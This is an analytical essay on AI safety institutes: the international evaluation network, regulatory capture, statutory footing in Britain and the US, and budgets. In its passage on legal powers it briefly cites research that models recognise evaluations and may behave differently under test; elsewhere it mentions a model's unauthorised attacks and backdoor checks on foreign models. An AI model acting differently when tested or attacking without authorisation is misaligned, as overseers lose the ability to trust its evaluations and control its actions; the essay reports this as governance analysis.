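A threshold requires agreement on what to measure, how to measure it, how much risk to accept and what happens when a model crosses the line. The pilot exercise shows how hard it is to agree on how to measure. If the three institutes had set a limit of 80 on the reading test, Llama would have crossed it in the American test and stayed below it in the other two. The consequences would also have been unequal, because most of the companies affected were American and a regulator in the EU might have used the same threshold to justify an order. The American institute had just revised its draft guidance on misuse to remove the advice to set a fixed threshold for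 each threat.

### What analysts asked for

Several groups advised the network in 2024, before it had done much. CSIS gave the most specific advice, in a paper that had financial support from Microsoft. It pointed out that cooperation takes up scarce staff time and urged members to finish a few useful projects, starting with a research agenda and a common understanding of terms such as red teaming. CFG mostly described the institutes but also saw a tension between national interests and cooperation. *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarised an expert workshop at Oxford. Participants thought that institutes could evaluate models, develop standards and coordinate outside testers, and that a network might organise this work internationally.

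The network took a year to narrow its aims. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes, among others, had already dropped "safety" from their names (Hersey and Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*). The new name was more accurate, since all three of the network's joint exercises had been about methods of measurement.

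By February 2026 the members had agreed on eight principles for AI evaluation. For example, evaluators should state their purpose in advance and report how uncertain their results are. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists five questions the members had not settled, including whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm.

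Liz Kendall, the British Technology Secretary, promised guidance on best practice for July, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The network delivered it on time in Seoul, 20 months after its first meeting. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who test models for businesses and governments. Its advice on comparing models addresses the problem the pilot had exposed. Evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but they may give each model different instructions to find out the best it can do. They should also check automatic grades against human judgement on a sample of answers.

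This advice is sound but covers only a small part of the subject. It deals with automated tests that already exist, and leaves out red teaming, human uplift studies and most issues specific to testing agents. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results, although in 2024 the members had named this as an area for joint guidance. An evaluator can therefore use it to produce a reliable score, but not to decide whether the score is alarming. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

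The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) raised the question of a secretariat. The network's members chose a lighter arrangement and made the UK "Network Coordinator" in December 2025, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They have not announced a permanent staff. CSIS had wanted meetings about every six months, and the network roughly managed this, meeting in San Francisco, Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul in 20 months.

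CSIS also thought that whoever contributed most should lead, and hoped that this would be the United States. Britain had helped to lead all three exercises, so by that standard it had earned the role. The United States still had influence, as it hosted the San Diego meeting and the July 2026 guidance builds on a NIST draft about automated tests.

IAPS outlined a tiered membership structure for the network, and CSIS suggested that new members should first show they could contribute. Neither idea has been used much so far, because the network had the same ten members in July 2026 as in November 2024. Britain has also pursued wider cooperation through separate agreements with Canada and France, and later with Australia. In April 2026 Kendall named Germany among the "middle powers" with which Britain would work on AI security. Germany had endorsed the Seoul Statement but never joined the network.

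CSIS advised members to use their different strengths, and *AI Safety Institutes* suggested specialising by region or subject. Members did this largely through the exercises. Singapore took charge of languages and everyday risks, Britain led on cyber-attack, and the others worked in their own languages. In 2026 members also divided up some of the unsettled questions, with Singapore writing about tests of whole systems and France about priorities when money is short. Members have not announced any division of the most expensive work. For instance, no institute tests new models for biological risk on behalf of the other nine, and companies would have to agree before one could.

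*AI Safety Institutes* identified the confidentiality of findings as a main obstacle to cooperation, because test results can reveal trade secrets and weaknesses that matter to national security. The members' different legal powers make the problem worse, since a company may talk openly to British testers but hesitate if its answers could reach the AI Office, which can fine it.

In February 2026 the network's members still listed what to share as an open question. The Canadian institute then proposed, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, that evaluators should disclose enough for others to understand and trust their results but could withhold dangerous details, such as test questions about biological weapons. This rule covers publishing and does not settle when one government may pass a secret finding to another. The network also played no visible part in the autumn 2026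 talks about British access to unreleased American models.

**China.** China had not joined the institutes' international network by July 2026, though individual Chinese experts attended some of the San Francisco meetings, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* Ziosi and colleagues counted a Chinese network among the bodies that might do similar work to the institutes, and IAPS discussed whether to include China. In February 2025, China launched what it called its own counterpart to the institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

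American policy makes an invitation to China unlikely. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST gave "counter authoritarian influence" as one aim of American participation and promised to keep advocating for US interests in the network. The joint exercises mostly used open models and public tests, so they could in principle include Chinese researchers without revealing much. But the members decide by consensus or by opting in, according to CSIS, so American opposition would probably keep China out.

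## Was it right to concentrate on severe risks and to work closely with the companies?

Critics questioned what the institutes had chosen to study and how much they depended on the companies. In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues collected three criticisms: the institutes might specialise too much, they might duplicate existing organisations, and their closeness to industry might affect their impartiality.

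### The case for a narrow mandate

Very few people in 2023 could test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. If the small institutes of 2024 had also taken on hiring software, medical chatbots and facial recognition, they could have assigned only a few people to each.

Araujo and colleagues add that AI will affect many sectors, and that the agencies already responsible for them are usually better placed to deal with the effects. A financial regulator, for example, knows how banks decide on loans. No agency had comparable knowledge of frontier models, which were changing fast.

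*AI Safety Institutes* points out that some national security tests also need secret information that only governments hold. A university can check a chatbot for racial bias without such information.

In Britain, other public bodies already had duties that covered everyday harms. At least 13 regulators have remits relating to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Mary-Ann Stephenson of the Equality and Human Rights Commission told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that her organisation's remit covers the Human Rights Act and the Equality Act.

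Severe misuse is also easier to test for. A hacking challenge has a single right answer, but whether a reply is biased depends on who is asking, what they will use it for and which definition of fairness the tester applies.

The last argument for concentrating on severe risks is the size of the harm they could cause. Ilott and Leung began *Our First Year*, their review of the British institute, by recalling that world leaders had spoken of catastrophic harm at Bletchley and that the country's cyber agency expected AI to increase the number and impact of cyberattacks within two years. A lender that finds its software is biased can correct it and compensate people, at least in part, but nobody can repair the harm of an epidemic that way.

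### What the institutes left out

In *Safety first?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for more than a longer list of subjects, because it objected to treating safety as a property of a model. Drug regulators know roughly who will take a medicine and why, so they can weigh its benefits against its side effects. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so testers can't make a comparable judgement. Developers may also change a product after the test in ways that override its safety features, so a safety institute could have tested one version while billions of people used another.

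The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) supports this argument with evidence from interviews with 16 experts from AI companies, evaluation firms, universities and civil society, held between January and April 2024. Thirteen of them said that evaluations can show that a model is unsafe but cannot prove that it is safe. Twelve noted that the people most likely to be affected by AI were not involved in designing the tests. Independent evaluators said that their clients had never asked about involving these people.

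Without them, a test can miss a problem. The researchers cite a study that found covert racism in a language model's responses to a dialect. A test for explicit racism might not detect this, but people who speak the dialect would be more likely to think of checking for it.

The study is based on just sixteen interviews, and the experts were describing the whole field, including the companies' own testing, so it is only indirect evidence about the institutes. But it does weaken one argument for the narrow mandate, because the interviewees found it hard to say what results meant in the real world for chemical, biological and nuclear risks as well as for bias. Severe risks are easier to score than everyday harms, but the scores are not always easier to interpret. If a model's score on a weapons test goes up, for example, nobody can easily say how much the danger has increased.

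Other critics feared that focusing on severe risks would distract governments from existing harms. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* reported that 11 organisations at the Bletchley summit signed an open letter about such harms, including discrimination and job losses. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was suspicious because so many companies had readily accepted a risk-based approach. She wanted regulation to start from people's rights.

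It is hard to test whether the institutes drew attention away from these harms, because nobody knows what ministers would have done without them. In February 2026, regulators told British MPs that they needed more money and closer cooperation to deal with AI's effects on human rights, Computer Weekly reported. The division of labour made sense, but the government had not given the other agencies the means to do their part. This mattered more after the British institute dropped bias from its remit in 2025.

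The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that the British institute work with sector regulators to test products where people use them. Testing could begin with the government's own pilots, such as Red Box, an AI tool for officials. It would also cover the people and procedures around each product, and systems that were not at the frontier. Established safety regulators typically cost over £100 million a year to run, as much as ministers first gave the whole taskforce. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that industry might have to pay through fees or levies.

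This plan called for a much larger system of regulation than an institute with about 30 researchers could have provided. For a body of that size, concentrating on severe risks was the better choice. But the critics were right that the institute's results could not support general claims about whether AI was safe.

The same disagreement has continued over newer proposals for independent verification organisations, which would be licensed expert bodies that check whether AI systems meet set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that current plans concentrate on catastrophic risks and on models. It argues that these bodies should also be able to assess applications in the settings where people use them.

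### The complaint that safety work harms innovation

Some critics thought the institutes paid too much attention to harm of any kind. Araujo and colleagues found this view mainly among American interest groups, who worried that restrictions would slow American companies competing with China. European groups had similar concerns about the AI Act.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that lawmakers know little about a new technology, so they are strongly influenced by how people first describe the problem. If the description focuses mainly on possible harms, lawmakers lean towards controls, which industry lobbyists can then try to shape in their favour. Complicated rules can favour large companies, which can usually afford to comply when small competitors may not be able to.

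This is a reasonable warning about regulation, but it is a weak argument against the institutes of 2023 and 2024, which could not delay a release. Developers that took part mostly had to provide some staff time. Ministers have also presented the British institute as good for business. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that it worked with security experts to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth".

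The complaint that "regulation stifles innovation" is also useful to companies that want weaker rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 news articles and found that it was one of the most common justifications for industry influence over AI policy. The complaint may be right, but its frequent use is a good reason to ask for evidence each time.

Araujo and colleagues suggested that institutes answer both sets of critics by publishing their priorities and explaining why they ranked them that way, as NIST had done for its work on AI standards. This would not have satisfied people who reject the institutes' purpose, but it would have let outsiders see whether an institute was postponing a subject such as bias or abandoning it.

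### What regulatory capture means

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. In the oldest account, from the economist George Stigler in 1971, established firms support strict rules that keep competitors out. Later accounts include firms that get rules weakened or left unenforced.

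Under this definition, influence alone is not capture. Officials need technical knowledge that companies have, and a company may persuade them of something true and useful. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies three features that make AI especially prone to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about American AI policy. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, for example by steering discussion towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned selective control of information. These are counts of experts who raised each concern, and do not measure how often capture happens. Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of industry influence in the articles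 they analysed, but they do not claim to measure the extent of capture either.

Companies could influence what an institute tests, what it publishes, and what ministers conclude from its work, even if it has no regulatory powers and so no rules to relax in their favour.

### How companies might influence an institute

An institute that needs a company's consent to test its next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. Access to models also helps with hiring, and the AI Security Institute has offered potential recruits "priority access to top models". Experts interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute said that access often depended on an evaluator's relationship with the company, and that this could compromise the evaluator's independence.

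The British institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute says that it is an independent evaluator and keeps some methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. This is a good reason to hide test questions, but it does not justify concealing from the public which companies have refused access.

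The institute has also published results unfavourable to the companies, such as its findings on weak safeguards in 2024 and on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in 2026. This is evidence against serious capture, though outsiders cannot see what the institute decided not to publish.

Staff have moved between the companies and the institutes from the beginning. The British government's main protections were its normal rules on conflicts of interest and on jobs taken after leaving government, and the sale of Ian Hogarth's stake in Anthropic.

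A later case shows that such rules can allow an arrangement that Parliament finds unacceptable. Matt Clifford, the former vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board, took a job at Anthropic while he chaired ARIA, the government's research agency, which was an Anthropic customer. Officials assessed the conflict and approved controls, but the chair of the Commons science committee called the arrangement a clear conflict of interest, and Clifford left ARIA within days of the matter reaching Parliament (The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*). The case did not involve the institute, and there is no sign that it affected any test.

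Selling shares removes a financial interest but not friendships or shared assumptions. Wei and colleagues call this kind of influence cultural capture. Officials may accept a view more readily from people they know, admire or see as part of their own group. The paper recommends conflict-of-interest reviews and better pay for regulators to protect against the revolving door between government and industry, but it offers no remedy for cultural capture.

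The British institute did recruit some leaders from elsewhere, including universities and GCHQ. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that Adam Beaumont's appointment would cement the institute's focus on national security. Such appointments make the institute less dependent on people from the AI companies, but recruits from intelligence agencies may bring those agencies' assumptions with them.

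Working closely with companies may have given them influence over which tests count. The official programme at Bletchley used the term "frontier AI", which Scientific American linked to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In its first-year review, the British AI Safety Institute listed industry, universities and foreign governments as its partners in defining the levels of risk that should trigger a response. Many evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that existing tests suited companies better than the public, because firms put performance and threats to their reputation first.

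The American guidance on misuse is a useful test of the two-part definition of capture. Industry clearly tried to influence the text, and the second draft dropped the fixed threshold for each threat. It is less clear that this change went against the public interest, because nobody could measure the risk well.

The institutes can also point to tests that companies did not design, such as the British institute's private questions. A company looking for flattering results would probably not have asked for tests of whether its model could help someone make a weapon. Mitchell had a different fear, that even a debate about risks would help companies more than the people whose rights needed protection.

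Araujo and colleagues report a concern that voluntary cooperation through the institutes may weaken support for effective regulation. Leading AI companies endorsed the British institute when it was announced, according to the trade association techUK (2024). Sunak presented the institute as a way to learn before legislating.

By late 2026 Britain still had no law requiring developers to submit frontier models for testing. In a House of Lords debate that June, Lord Holmes called for an end to the "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach" (Parallel Parliament (2026)). In the Commons, an MP also suggested that voluntary commitments through the institute were not enough. The minister replied that existing rules apply where people use AI, and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government power to regulate more chatbots. Neither point addresses who should test a model before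 its release.

The delay fits the critics' account but does not prove it. Ministers also hoped that AI would bring growth, and that alone could explain their caution. And the institute may have strengthened the case for a law. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving credits the institute with doing much to sharpen the discussion of AI risks within government.

### Overlap with other organisations

Araujo and colleagues describe three kinds of overlap. The early institutes, all founded by rich countries, overlapped with the United Nations, which already offered a forum that included China and developing countries. They also overlapped with standards organisations, which already had expertise and legitimacy, and a second set of bodies could blur responsibility and add bureaucracy. Finally, the institutes risked repeating each other's work, because most of them ran general evaluations that had little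 to do with their own country.

The main proposed remedy was specialisation. Japan and the Netherlands are important in making computer chips, so they could study how to govern computing power. Britain and Canada could use their researchers to lead on science, while the EU and Brazil could concentrate on regulation. Smaller countries might share a regional institute. The institutes could also supply technical work for standards and scientific reports to international organisations that represent more countries, though this might slow the work down.

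The paper acknowledges that specialisation could make it harder for a research institute to share information with a partner that also regulates. It proposes different levels of membership in the international network, with more information for members who accept more limits on what they do.

They also argued that some overlap is useful because one body may catch what another misses. The joint tests of 2024 support this. The American, British and Singaporean teams found faults in their scoring only because all three had run the same tests on the same model. Repeating a costly biological study in ten countries would be harder to justify. Overlap was the least serious of the three criticisms in the first years, when there was too little testing of frontier models.

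### Should the testers also have regulated?

According to Araujo and colleagues, an institute can work more easily with companies if it advises other agencies on risks and leaves regulation to them. There is also less reason to lobby a body that cannot grant or refuse permission. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central regulator would face pressure from many groups besides AI companies, including lawyers, health care firms and media companies whose income AI threatens.

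The best evidence for keeping testing separate from enforcement is that OpenAI was open with British testers before it released GPT-5. It might not have been so open with a body that could fine it.

Critics reply that a company could also have ignored the findings. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates several systems of AI governance. It rates the British institute's accountability as "adequate", because the institute publishes reports and open software, but its power to correct problems as "failing". The institute cannot require a developer to change a model, and nobody has to tell Parliament when a company refuses access. The paper rates both as "strong" for the US regulator of medical devices, which can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation.

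Two people interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's study considered evaluations pointless without enforcement. The study contrasts the companies' voluntary responses with the case of Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used racially biased facial recognition. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, made Rite Aid delete the models and data and banned it from using the technology for five years.

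The tests of 2024 had wide margins of error and could hardly have supported a decision to block a frontier model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers ranked exploring risks as the most workable use of evaluations at the time, followed by investigating a particular model or company, with licensing last. This ranking is in tension with *Safety first?*, which had argued two months earlier that testing means little without the power to refuse approval. The two positions are compatible if a government creates that power early and uses it sparingly until the tests improve.

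Legal powers would not have solved every problem with the tests either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites research in which models recognised, with up to 80% accuracy, that they were being evaluated. A model that behaves differently during a test could mislead a regulator as easily as an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation.

Separating a safety institute from regulation works best when there is a regulator to receive its findings. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the institutes as a "bridge" between scientific assessment and policy. Britain had 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, but none covered frontier models, so the institute's findings went mainly to ministers and developers. This was enough when a fix was easy and the company wanted it, as with GPT-5. If a finding had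 justified a long delay to a profitable release, no British authority could have ordered one. Keeping regulation out of the institute probably protected its technical work, but its findings lacked legal consequences because the government had not given any other body the power to act on them.

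## How well did their legal and political footing hold?

The British and American institutes had little legal protection because both governments had created them by executive decision. Politicians in both countries proposed to change this in 2024, but by December 2026 neither legislature had passed an act setting out its institute's existence and powers.

### Two attempts in Congress

In April 2024 Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. The bill would have authorised the US institute within NIST, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. An authorisation gives a federal body a basis in law and usually says how much Congress may spend on it. Congress provides the money through separate spending legislation. It had given the institute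 up to $10 million that way in March, without an authorisation. With an authorisation in place, a president who wanted to abolish the institute would have had to persuade Congress to repeal the law, or defy the law.

Four Democrats, four Republicans and an independent sponsored the bill, according to GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). More than 45 technology organisations, companies and advocacy groups urged Congress to pass it (PublicNow, 2024), and the committee approved it by voice vote on 31 July, MeriTalk reported. Cantwell did not report it to the full Senate until 18 December, after Donald Trump had won the presidential election and about two weeks before the Congress ended. The Senate took no further action, and the bill lapsed when the new Congress met in January.

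The second attempt came from a Republican, Jay Obernolte of California. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for his bill to write the institute's successor into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which Obernolte called insufficient for the centre's duties. He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman promised to settle the sum later.

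Five months later, Congress had still not passed a law, though the proposed sum had changed. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported on 24 November that Obernolte hoped to get a bill from that summer through the House before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027. This version would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

The proposal to give the centre a legal basis was probably part of a larger package. Obernolte had been working with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a framework that would combine it with safety rules for frontier models and override many state laws on AI. Their FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues noted in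 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that by December Trahan was rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, and that she might go ahead without Obernolte. The centre's legal basis had drawn no opposition in committee, but combining it with the dispute over state laws made it harder to pass.

The Democrats who take control of both chambers in January have several other plans, and not all of them need the centre. The American AI Security Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced on 10 November, would make pre-release reviews of powerful models compulsory and assign them to the National Security Agency rather than the centre. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews,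 CISA Resources*. Senator Mark Warner wants NIST to lead the testing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal agency to protect the public. Congress could therefore agree that the government should test models without establishing the centre in law.

### The British bill that never came

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 planned to put the British institute on a statutory footing. Lawyers expected a dedicated AI bill, but it had not appeared by September 2026, and there was no sign of progress under the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The last major legislation to touch on AI was a data bill, and arguments about copyright dominated its final stages.

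At the Labour Party conference that autumn, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain lacked the data centres and energy to build superintelligence and its copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) cites a lawyer who thought the minister was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil lawsuit from the copyright owners, but this falls short of a ban on developing models.

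Even if Narayan was right about copyright, his argument did not address the institute. The institute mostly tests models that American companies build in America, so a law against building such models in Britain would not protect its budget, mandate or access to the models it tests.

On 12 October, Narayan sounded more willing to legislate. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in a speech at Imperial College London (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the government had offered no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. On 1 December, Burnham's office listed commitments that included a cyber security bill, a cabinet committee on AI and an international agreement, but no law for the institute (10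 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

An act can define the institute's purpose broadly and leave the details to its directors. A detailed statute might have forced ministers to ask Parliament for permission each time they gave the institute new tasks, which they did three times in less than two years. That is an argument for leaving the institute without a statute, but lack of parliamentary time and fear of a wider fight over AI regulation are more likely reasons for the delay.

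### Britain changes the name, then the ministry

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after the Paris AI summit. The institute would now concentrate on national security risks and crime, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

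The institute also took on criminal misuse as a subject. A new team would study it with the Home Office, starting with problems such as AI-generated images of child abuse. It would also work with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise.

In the same announcement, the ministry said it and Anthropic had agreed to explore using the company's models in public services. A unit separate from the institute had negotiated the deal, but ministers were now seeking Anthropic as a partner for growth while their institute tested its models for dangers.

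In July 2026 Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as part of a government reorganisation, and moved the institute to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Narayan, who oversees it, gained a seat at the cabinet table. The institute continued to test models and publish results. At the end of November its website still described it as part of the old department, so the move may have made little difference to its daily work.

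After the move, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million on 24 October, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Treasury said the money was for developing standards to guard against AI's risks, as Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reported. Narayan had also asked the institute to work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture and digital department on ways to contain AI agents that cause serious incidents (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). This work would be closer to emergency response than anything in the institute's founding paper.

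### The American institute under a new president

President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, EO 14110, in his first week back in office in January 2025. The repeal removed the duties the US institute had been carrying out but did not close it, because the Commerce Department had set it up and could keep it. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February.

The department decided the institute's future four months later. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". Its new tasks, as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists them, were less of a break than his language. The centre would:

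- help companies write voluntary standards for the security of AI systems;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for risks to national security, with an emphasis on cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- assess foreign AI systems and look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour;
- help resist foreign rules that the administration considered excessive.

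The centre stayed in NIST, and its first two priorities continued the institute's work under Biden. Assessing rivals' models and opposing foreign regulation were new, and both tied the centre more closely to American commercial interests.

The more serious disruption came in 2026. In April the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. His replacement, Chris Fall, who had worked at the Department of Energy in Trump's first term, resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's departure without explaining it and made Arvind Raman acting director, Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported. Raman already ran NIST, so the centre had only part of his time. It still had no permanent director in November.

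The centre had also stopped publishing its safety assessments of particular AI systems. In August, members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Some of its technical work continued. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre under an agreement from February 2025. The government had chosen the subject, and the questions cover knowledge useful both for legitimate chemistry and for making something dangerous. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might have a harmful use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. DualChem is evidence that the centre could still produce a useful test, but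 a company announced the results, and a benchmark does not replace the government's own published judgement of a new model.

By then the centre had its third name. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reports that in late September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The 2025 renaming had come with a new mandate, but this one seems to have followed from the president's choice of words.

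### Executive Order 14409

While the centre was losing directors, the administration became more interested in testing. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for examining the hacking abilities of new models.

A small group of national security officials builds a classified benchmark for advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model meets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". A participating developer then makes that model available to the government for up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

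The White House said it had finalised the framework on 3 August. It did not publish the document, the measures testers would use or the date when companies would start, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

The centre's exact role is therefore hard to establish. CNA reported in October that the centre has a part in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, and it still has working relationships with developers. But under EO 14409 the NSA, not the centre, controls the threshold that determines which models go through the process. Biden's memorandum of October 2024 had already left classified cyber tests to the NSA.

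The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to this concentration of authority. The same official helps set the standard and decides whether a model has met it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake. Nor has the government published criteria for trusted partners, so a company cannot tell why it did or did not qualify. The paper makes two proposals:

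- The Defense Department should appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.
- NIST should publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and the federal cyber security agency.

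The first proposal would bring in expertise without much new hiring, but it would cause some delay. It would also solve only part of the problem, because the research centres, though independent of the developers, would still rely for contracts on the defence and security agencies whose standards they would be checking. Publishing the criteria for partners looks easier and would give NIST a public role in a process that is otherwise mostly secret.

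### Influence or independence

On 12 October The Information reported, according to CNA, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre, which would have been around the time of the April dismissal. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

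All these sources were anonymous, and the two reports may describe different stages of one plan. Together, the reports make it fairly certain that control was moving from the Commerce Department to the White House.

The White House's reason, an official told The Information, was that problems coordinating with the department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. Others told the Associated Press that proximity to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible for a body whose budget had not grown since 2024. A test is also more useful if someone with authority learns the result before the model is released.

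The British institute provides some support for this argument. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, wrote that in July AI had seemed a "largely peripheral" matter to Burnham. By the start of December he had taken personal charge of the subject. Commentators attributed the change to a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and to a letter from the institute's directors about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). A unit in an ordinary ministry might have found it harder to get such a warning to him.

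Critics of the American change fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the president or the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, which lets it act at its own discretion and in secret. He thought this pushed aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government tests would have if the government also encouraged companies to evaluate themselves or hire their own evaluators.

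Nobody has identified any finding that the White House altered. The critics' best evidence is that the assessments stopped appearing, which happened before the reported moves in October. A busy acting director, a staff shortage or a deliberate decision could each explain why they stopped.

Both institutes now work close to the head of government, so closeness alone cannot be what threatens independence. The British government announced its move, and the institute has named directors and still publishes test results. The American arrangement became public through anonymous officials, and outsiders can no longer compare the centre's findings with what the administration tells them. But the British position is less secure than it looks, because Burnham, who asked the institute to publish its letter, or a later prime minister could ask it not to publish the next one.

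### Comparing the money and the staff

Press reports compare annual budgets with sums that cover several years or include programmes that have little to do with testing models.

| Sum | What it pays for | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | The American centre | Fiscal year 2026 | Appropriated, Roll Call |
| $20 million a year | The American centre | 2027 to 2032 | Proposed in June 2026, Roll Call |
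| $100 million a year | The American centre | 2027 to 2029 | Proposed, Vedomosti |
| £120 million extra | The British institute | Not announced | Budget of October 2026, AFP |
| £500 million extra | AI testing, cyber defence, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils | Not announced | Budget of October 2026, 10 Downing Street |

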